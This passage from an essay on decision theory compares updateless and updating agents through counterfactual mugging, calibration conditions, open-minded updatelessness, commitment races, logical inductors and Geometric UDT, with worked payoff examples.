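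*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* raises a problem for MacAskill's version. If the agent did not foresee the offer and the coin could only have landed tails, even a disposition to pay has no value by the agent's updated beliefs. The essay instead proposes a separate "commitment theory", under which an agent should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would determine which acts are rational, and commitment theory would cover when to make one's later self act irrationally. In the bomb case, such an agent takes the left box out of loyalty to its earlier self, without believing this is the best act.

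An agent that could make this commitment would have no reason to avoid free information, so in practice the proposal gives the same result as updatelessness. But on this proposal, an agent loses the motive to avoid evidence only by making itself act irrationally on tails, and an agent that is rational in every act would still pay to keep the coin covered. Anyone who thinks the fault lies in updating has to say that the act on tails is rational.

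### Demski's reply

Demski rejects the idea that the two theories answer different questions, and argues that decision theorists often misunderstand what a decision problem is. Many think of it as a set of beliefs and a list of available acts, and ask what they would advise someone in that position. Demski calls this the advice stance. Demski prefers the design stance for this purpose, in which one imagines building an agent, putting it into a situation and seeing how well it does. A decision problem must then include an account of how an agent comes to be in it. Demski made the same demand in reply to MacAskill in 2019, arguing that the bomb story includes a predictor with a known error rate, which already fixes the chance that an agent ever sees a bomb.

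A decision procedure maps beliefs and available acts to an act. A decision problem maps a whole decision procedure to a history of the world, possibly with some randomness. The problem may run the procedure more than once, as when the coin has landed heads and a predictor asks what the agent would have done on tails.

The design stance needs some condition to make the test fair, since an agent with false beliefs about its situation may do badly through no fault of its decision theory. Demski's condition is observation calibration. Let P_D be the true probabilities when procedure D makes the choices. The problem is calibrated for D if, after any observation o that has a chance of occurring, the agent's credence in every proposition h is

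Cr(h after o) = P_D(h | o).

Demski applies this to the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, though smoking itself is harmless. Causal agents that enjoy smoking all smoke, whether or not they have the gene. A causal agent that knows this about itself cannot believe that its smoking is a sign of the gene. The usual version of the problem is therefore not calibrated for such agents, and Demski thinks we should not judge them by it.

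The condition also bears on the free medical test that policy-level EDT refused. It refused because people who plan to take the test are more often anxious, and so more often ill. But agents that reliably follow policy-level EDT would all refuse, whether they were anxious or calm. Their refusal would be no evidence of health. If the overall rate of illness is 0.15 and their choice tells them nothing about it, taking the test and having the treatment only if ill is worth −12, compared with −15 for going untreated. They should take the test. So calibration removes one of the cases in which policy-level EDT avoids free information, as long as nothing but the decision rule determines what the agent does. (A calibrated agent may also give some acts a probability of zero, which EDT cannot handle, so Demski suggests giving every act a small chance of happening by mistake.)

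Counterfactual mugging meets the condition both for agents that pay and for agents that refuse, since both are correctly certain of tails when they see tails. Demski then compares their average payoffs over the whole problem, which are $450 for agents that pay and nothing for agents that refuse. By that measure, the updateless agent, which pays, has the better design.

Demski also considers a stricter condition that favours updating. It counts every occasion on which an agent has a given set of beliefs, including occasions inside a predictor's simulation. If, whenever the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates the agent being asked for $100, then half of the agents being asked are simulations, and a calibrated agent can be only 50% confident of tails. An updating evidential agent then values paying at $450 and pays. Demski prefers the first condition because it seems to cover more problems,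 including those where a predictor imagines an agent who is sure of something false, but leaves open whether the two conditions are equally general.

### Advice for someone who has seen tails

Suppose someone has seen the coin land tails and asks whether to hand over the $100. They know all about the predictor and have no false beliefs. Calibration gives them no reason to pay, since it only ensures that their beliefs are correct. The only reason to pay comes from Demski's next step, which averages over heads and tails. But this person is asking whether heads should still count, so the reply begs the question as an argument addressed to them.

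Demski's wording allows for this, because the conclusion depends on agreeing to judge procedures by their average performance. That is a reasonable standard for a designer who doesn't yet know how the coin will land. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might build such an agent but denies that this shows its acts are rational. He adds that the best design depends on the environment. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second predictor, who rewards only those who would refuse the first. If the second predictor gives $1,000 and the agent expects to meet her with probability p, paying the first on tails is worth $450(1 − p) and refusing is worth $1,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

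Critics of updateless choice have no neutral argument either. MacAskill's principle assumes that an agent should compare acts while holding fixed what it has observed, which defenders of updateless choice deny. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make a similar point about the argument that two-boxing is better whatever the box contains. They say that each decision theory has its own way of imagining what would happen if the agent acted differently, and so its own test of when one act is better than another in every case. MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares beg the question when they claim that their theory earns the most utility. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his verdict on blackmail from premises that both sides accept.

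Demski has a further argument that doesn't rely on averages. An agent in nature is a collection of decisions that serve common purposes, and good advice should not set them against one another. One precise version of this idea rejects a way of choosing if another is at least as good as judged at every decision point, and better as judged at some. This seems to me a better argument against paying to avoid information than against refusing to pay on tails. An agent that pays $200 to keep the coin covered ends up $200 poorer, on heads and on tails, than one that looks and carries out the same plan. But an agent that refuses to pay on tails saves $100 there, so switching to paying would not be better as judged at every decision point.

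Demski accepts something like this. Under a proposal that Demski describes as unfinished, an agent may include how the coin landed in what it cares about, so that it wants money in the actual world and gives no weight to what it would have won on heads. Such an agent may refuse the mugger without any conflict among its decisions. But if it cares only about the world in which the coin landed as it did, and regards its answer there as costing either $100 or nothing, it would also have no reason to say yes while the coin is covered. The hardest agent to defend is one that says yes while the coin is covered, would say no on seeing tails, and pays to avoid looking.

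## Dependence on the prior, and learning facts of logic

In ordinary problems, such as the Red Rum bet, an updateless agent responds to evidence just as an updating agent does, even if its prior is poor.

Suppose an agent starts 99% confident that a coin is fair and 1% confident that it always lands heads, and then sees ten heads in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 1/1,024, so the fair coin now has a weight of 0.99/1,024, or about 0.001, against 0.01 for the coin that always lands heads. An updating agent becomes about 91% confident that the coin always lands heads. An updateless agent compares the same two weights when choosing what to do after ten heads, so it also bets on heads. A poor prior does little lasting harm here because the evidence soon outweighs it.

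### Weights that evidence cannot change

Evidence loses this power when someone rewards an agent in one situation for what it would do in another. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), on updateless decision theory (UDT), describes an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updating agent. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, even though it can see that it is on Earth and there are no lizards.

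The lizards could reward anything. Say that they give $1 million to agents that would burn $5,000 on finding themselves on Earth, and that the agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of only 1%. A policy of burning the money is then worth

0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 5,000 = $5,050,

and a policy of keeping it is worth nothing. So the agent arrives on Earth, sees where it is and burns $5,000. An updating agent would keep the money. So would an updateless agent that had given Lizard World a probability of one in a billion, but the first agent can't move towards that figure, however long it looks around.

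This agent has no motive to avoid looking, because it can examine Earth as closely as it likes and still carry out its plan. The policy-based defence of free information therefore holds in this case. But the defence shows only that looking does no harm as measured by the agent's prior, and this prior is a bad measure of harm.

Other lizards might reward people who keep their money, but these strange possibilities cancel out only if their weights in the prior and their rewards happen to be equal. Demski also points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds.

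A less fanciful version needs only one coin. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging, with the original reward of $10,000, lands tails and the predictor collects her $100. A week later she makes the same offer about the same toss, and says she will do so every week forever. Each payment has a prior value of $4,950, so the updateless agent never stops paying. Demski expects many readers who would pay in the first few weeks to feel foolish by the hundredth, having paid $10,000 for the sake of a result that did not occur.

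A defender can reply that an updateless agent departs from what is best on Earth only when it has a good reason, such as a large enough gain elsewhere. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior need not be a good one. Philosophers describing a decision problem assume that the prior fits it, for example that the coin really is fair. An agent outside a thought experiment has to learn what problem it faces, and updateless choice can keep what it learns from affecting what it does.

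### Which prior, and from when

Demski concedes that needing a prior is a real drawback of updateless decision theory. Causal and evidential decision theory choose an act from the agent's present beliefs and options (the causal theory also needs causal information). Updateless decision theory needs a prior as well, because present credences may not settle which policy was best. An agent that has conditionalized on tails has credence 1 in tails, whether it started at 0.5 or at 0.99. But a policy of paying $100 on tails to receive $1,000 on heads has an expected value of $450 if the agent started at 0.5 and −$89 if it started at 0.99.

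An agent that remembers its earlier credences can return to them, but it must decide how far back to go. Meacham chooses the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence, so the agent relies on the beliefs that experience has improved least. If the agent returns to a later date instead, it uses more knowledge but gives up more of the bargains that an earlier self would have welcomed.

Demski argues that even a convinced defender of updateless choice would want some learning about the prior itself. In one example, people are building an AI that will follow updateless decision theory with the human prior, and they have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The AI will be able to tell which is correct. If it stays updateless about which prior is correct and compromises between the two, the result could be disastrous by the standard of the correct one, so its designers would want it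 to update. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

### Possibilities the prior left out

A prior can also omit a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, examine this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can dare or swerve. In their version, Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first, and she sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to dare whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve.

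But some opponents may be crazy and dare no matter what. If Alice assigns probability p to her opponent being crazy, always daring is worth −10p, while swerving when he dares is worth −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose that crazy opponents have never occurred to Alice. She plans to dare, but then sees her opponent dare, which she had thought impossible, and realizes that he may be crazy. If she is what Macé and colleagues call closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes against a crazy opponent. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If the revised prior gives a crazy opponent probability 1/2, daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

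Open-minded updatelessness can be exploited. A sane opponent who foresees this will dare on purpose to make Alice think of crazy opponents, and she will get −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever revising would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into the crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues show that no version of the theory can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality.

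So merely thinking of a possibility can leave an agent worse off. Alice originally assumed that every opponent was sane. Judged by that prior, she loses 1 because she thought of crazy opponents. Choosing a policy in advance does not prevent this, since she cannot plan a response to an idea she has not had.

There is also no agreed way to set the new prior. One popular rule assigns some probability to the new possibility and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Critics object that discovering a possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) examines whether the standard arguments for conditionalizing can be extended to such discoveries, and finds that they support several rules, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. One of the proposal's originators adds, in a comment on Demski's essay,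 that an open-minded agent may also revise its prior by reflecting on how priors ought to be set. A sensible agent could then discard Lizard World if it found a principle that justified doing so.

### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so an ideal agent has nothing to learn from calculation. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume this logical omniscience. They develop a theory for agents with limited computing power, who can be as unsure of a distant digit of pi as of a coin toss.

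In logical counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, she pays $1,000 to agents that would have paid had it been odd. She must not have picked the digit because she knew whether it was odd or even. For an agent that has not calculated the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying is worth $450, just as it is with a coin. An updating evidential agent would pay up to $450 to avoid calculating the digit, just as it would to avoid seeing the coin.

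Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, an odd digit could never have been even, so an agent that pays gives up $100 for the sake of something that was impossible all along. It is also hard to say how the predictor should work out what the agent would have done if mathematics had been different. And hardly anyone would pay if she had used the first digit after the decimal point, which everyone knows is 1. An agent that is updateless about some mathematical facts therefore has to treat others as known, and it is unclear which ones.

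An agent cannot simply be updateless about all facts of logic, because it needs mathematics to choose a policy. Ten yes-or-no observations can occur in 1,024 different sequences. If the agent has two acts to choose from after each complete sequence, it has 2 to the power 1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits, which is too many to evaluate. A real agent estimates the value of some policies and uses the estimates to decide where to look further. Each estimate is something it has learned. It could try to plan beforehand how to respond to every possible estimate, but that would take still more calculation.

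This exposes a gap in the policy-based defence of free information. The proof applies to what an agent learns after choosing its policy, but not to what it learns by thinking about which policy to choose.

### Learning a fact and ignoring it

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this leads to a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of not updating. An agent that learns the digit can use it wherever it is useful, but may then act differently than it would have if the digit had been even, and so lose the mugger's reward. The agent faces the same choice about every other fact it might learn.

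The trade-off disappears if the agent can foresee exactly how the fact will matter. Suppose it may meet either the mugger or a quiz host who pays $1,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd. Knowing the digit raises the agent's expected winnings from the host by $500, since it could otherwise only guess. It can calculate the digit, give the host the right answer and pay the mugger whatever the digit is. Soto accepts this, but thinks agents usually cannot foresee which situations they will face, or which facts will help or hurt them.

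Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because for them learning is just responding to new information as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent may learn whatever it likes, but said the problem is that the agent must choose in advance which facts its actions will depend on, and may choose badly.

Soto argues that an agent cannot learn everything first and decide afterwards what to use without losing the benefit of not updating. If the procedure for deciding depends on the information, the agent's choices already vary with what it has learned, and the benefit is gone. If the procedure does not depend on the information, the agent was updateless about it all along. In the digit example, an agent that has found the digit to be odd, and only then asks whether to use this fact, sees that ignoring it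 would cost $100 and bring nothing in return. It will ignore the fact only if it decided to do so before learning it.

Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that information should never hurt an agent, because the agent can always do what it would have done without it. On this view, an agent that notices that it wants to avoid the truth has found a fault in its own policy and should fix it.

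The two sides disagree about what the ignorant self can do. The commenter assumes a prior from which the agent can compute its best policy, including the right response to every fact it might learn, so there is always a sensible answer to what the ignorant self would have done. Soto has in mind an agent that must fix its policy before it has thought much, and whose ignorant self may have had a foolish plan or none. The set-inclusion proof supports the commenter only if the agent can compute its best policy, because adding policies to a menu cannot make the best one worse but can make it harder to find.

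Soto's dilemma shows that no rule for ignoring information can work for every prior. It is a weaker objection to finding a decent rule for the beliefs that people or machines actually have. For example, an agent might decide early on to use all of mathematics except when someone has staked money on what it would have done if the mathematics had been different. Soto grants that the problem may be solvable in particular cases like this.

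### Committing before thinking

The trade-off matters most when agents try to predict one another. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so do not care whether someone's past malice produced their options. If two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other's best response is then to swerve. Each therefore has a motive to commit as early as possible, before thinking about what it is doing.

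If both drivers have Alice's payoffs, and each is 95% confident that the other will swerve for someone who has already committed, then committing at once is worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and is known to respond sensibly, can expect the other to commit first, which is worth −1. So both drivers commit without looking and get −10 each.

A driver can learn what the other driver will do by watching them or by thinking hard about their situation, which amounts to a rough simulation of them. That thinking may reveal a reason to swerve. Soto imagines a driver who notices this and commits immediately to avoid thinking further.

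A driver with a settled policy of daring would not need to stop thinking about its opponent, because it would dare even if it learned that this would cause a crash. A driver would still have a motive to avoid information if it had not yet settled on a policy and what it learned might lead it to choose a weaker one. It would also have this motive if the opponent reacted to the act of looking, since the invariance condition would then fail.

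One suggestion from the discussion of Soto's essay is to resist bullies often enough that they don't benefit from bullying. If the drivers agree to let a fair coin decide who swerves, each expects −0.5. A driver who finds that the other has committed to daring can dare in return with probability x, which gives the bully an expected payoff of −10x. If x is above 5%, the bully does worse than with the coin. At 5%, the driver who resists expects −1.45, only 0.45 less than the −1 from giving in. Soto answers that the opponent may have a different idea of what is fair and may have committed to punishing those who resist, so whether resisting is worthwhile also depends on the prior.

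*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is more optimistic. It considers having both sides commit before either looks at the other's commitment. This removes the advantage of going first, but it does not by itself stop two drivers from blindly committing to dare.

Soto's essay responds to the idea that highly intelligent machines will avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. Greater intelligence makes it easier to do a fixed task, such as beating a human at Go, but not to beat an equally intelligent copy of oneself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, because as agents get better at cooperating, they also get better at taking advantage of one another.

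### Choosing a policy after a little thought

An agent that must think before it chooses a policy might think briefly, choose, and then think for longer while carrying out the policy. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) develops this idea with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor for a small number of steps, f(n), and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after n steps, where n is much larger than f(n), and returns an act.

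In the mugging with a digit of pi, such an agent learns to pay, as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. It chooses its policy while it still regards odd and even as equally likely, and the policy is already fixed when it learns the digit. It also learns to ignore the blackmail letter about termites, because its early beliefs already imply that paying does not lower the chance of an infestation.

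How well this works depends on f, and Demski offers no principled way to set it. One option Demski suggests is the logarithm of n, which would allow about 20 steps for choosing the policy when there are a million steps of later thought. A slower-growing f handles muggings with easier sums but bases the choice of policy on cruder beliefs. Richard Ngo later suggested adding a stage in which very early beliefs decide how slightly later beliefs will choose the policy. Soto replied that each extra stage protects further against learning too much but also creates more opportunity for silly decisions at the start.

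One failure persists whatever f is. An agent can get 5 by staying on its side of a bridge or 10 by crossing. But if it crosses as one of the random experiments by which it learns, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a statement that provably follows from its own provability is itself provable. So the agent proves that crossing leads to 0 and stays, although it could have crossed safely.

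An earlier design, described in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, had a more basic flaw. It kept the agent uncertain about which logical theory it was in, which is different from being uncertain about what a given computation will return.

### Updating on some things, or updating late

Many partly updateless theories are possible between updating on everything and updating on nothing. One commenter on Soto's essay proposed being updateless about observations while updating on the results of calculations. Vanessa Kosoy takes a similar position in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, relying on the prior for physics and on learning for logic. An agent of this kind never has to act as if it didn't know a theorem. It still pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging, and it has no motive to avoid looking into Newcomb's box.

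It loses the $450 when the mugger uses a digit of pi, and would pay to avoid calculating the digit. The commenter accepts this, arguing that such muggings are probably rare. Soto, following W. V. Quine, questions whether there is a sharp distinction between facts of logic and facts of observation. Soto also thinks that equivalent situations may be common in bargaining, where other agents may not give up the advantages of being updateless about logic. Another commenter defends the distinction, arguing that a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which enough computing power would reveal, while no amount of computing reveals how a coin landed.

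Demski considers using dates instead to decide which observations the agent takes into account. Under a condition called Eventual Learning, the agent always acts from an earlier standpoint, but that standpoint moves forward, so it eventually takes account of every observation. If the standpoint lags a year behind, then in the weekly mugging on a single coin the agent pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200 and then stops.

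The motive to avoid evidence returns after the delay. By the original prior, each further week of paying would have been worth $4,950, so at the outset the agent would give up a lot to prevent itself from ever taking the toss into account. Eventual Learning also doesn't specify how long the delay must be, so a standpoint with no delay at all would satisfy it.

Demski's imagined critic says that any agent that updates will want to redesign itself to stop updating. But in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own design, and suspected that one with a broad prior would change itself out of ignorance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several kinds of updateless agent preserve their properties over time.

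### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) leaves the prior in place but limits how much one hypothesis can lose for the benefit of another. Demski's example is an AI whose designers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and think the two equally likely. The AI will find out which within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In a second version, people's values also extend to what the AI would have done in the other case, so that puppy-lovers want puppies even in a world where people love rainbows. The policies have these prior values:

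| Policy | Values concern only the actual world | Values concern both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the updateless AI learns what people want and provides it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

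Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy π with the highest product of gains over that default, taken over all hypotheses h:

∏ₕ (E[U | π, h] − E[U | default, h]),

where no hypothesis may end up below its default. In the second version, the default gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would give them 200 and 0, so the puppy hypothesis would block it. No other policy improves on the default for both, so the AI makes what people actually value. By its original prior, that costs it 5.

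The same rule keeps the agent on Earth from burning $5,000 for the lizards, if Earth and Lizard World are separate parties. But it can also keep the agent from paying in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails are separate parties, the tails party only loses by paying, so an agent that has seen tails refuses. By its original prior, the agent would have done better to agree to pay without looking at the coin. If a single hypothesis covers both results of a fair coin, the agent pays. The theory's recommendation therefore depends on how one divides up the prior.

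With a different default, bargaining can lead to a compromise. In a sketch from 2024, Demski gives an agent $500, has the mugger approach it five times about the same coin toss, and assumes that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The product of final wealth on heads and on tails is highest if the agent pays twice, which leaves it with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails.

Demski acknowledges that the method fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Anything that helps one hurts the other, so the product of gains is never above zero and the agent has no reason to choose any improvement instead of the default. A very broad prior will contain many such pairs.

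A commenter on *Geometric UDT* questions whether the AI in the second version was making a mistake. The commenter argues that if people want their favourite thing equally in both worlds, whichever world is actual, it makes sense to produce the thing that is easier to make in both. Demski replies that this is right if the even odds describe what people want, but not if they express ignorance of what people want. In the second case, people know beforehand that they will do better by their true values if the AI learns them. The commenter was not persuaded that this distinction survives once both hypotheses extend to both worlds. The protection that bargaining provides is useful only to an agent that doesn't fully trust its prior, and such an agent has to decide which parts of the prior evidence may overrule.
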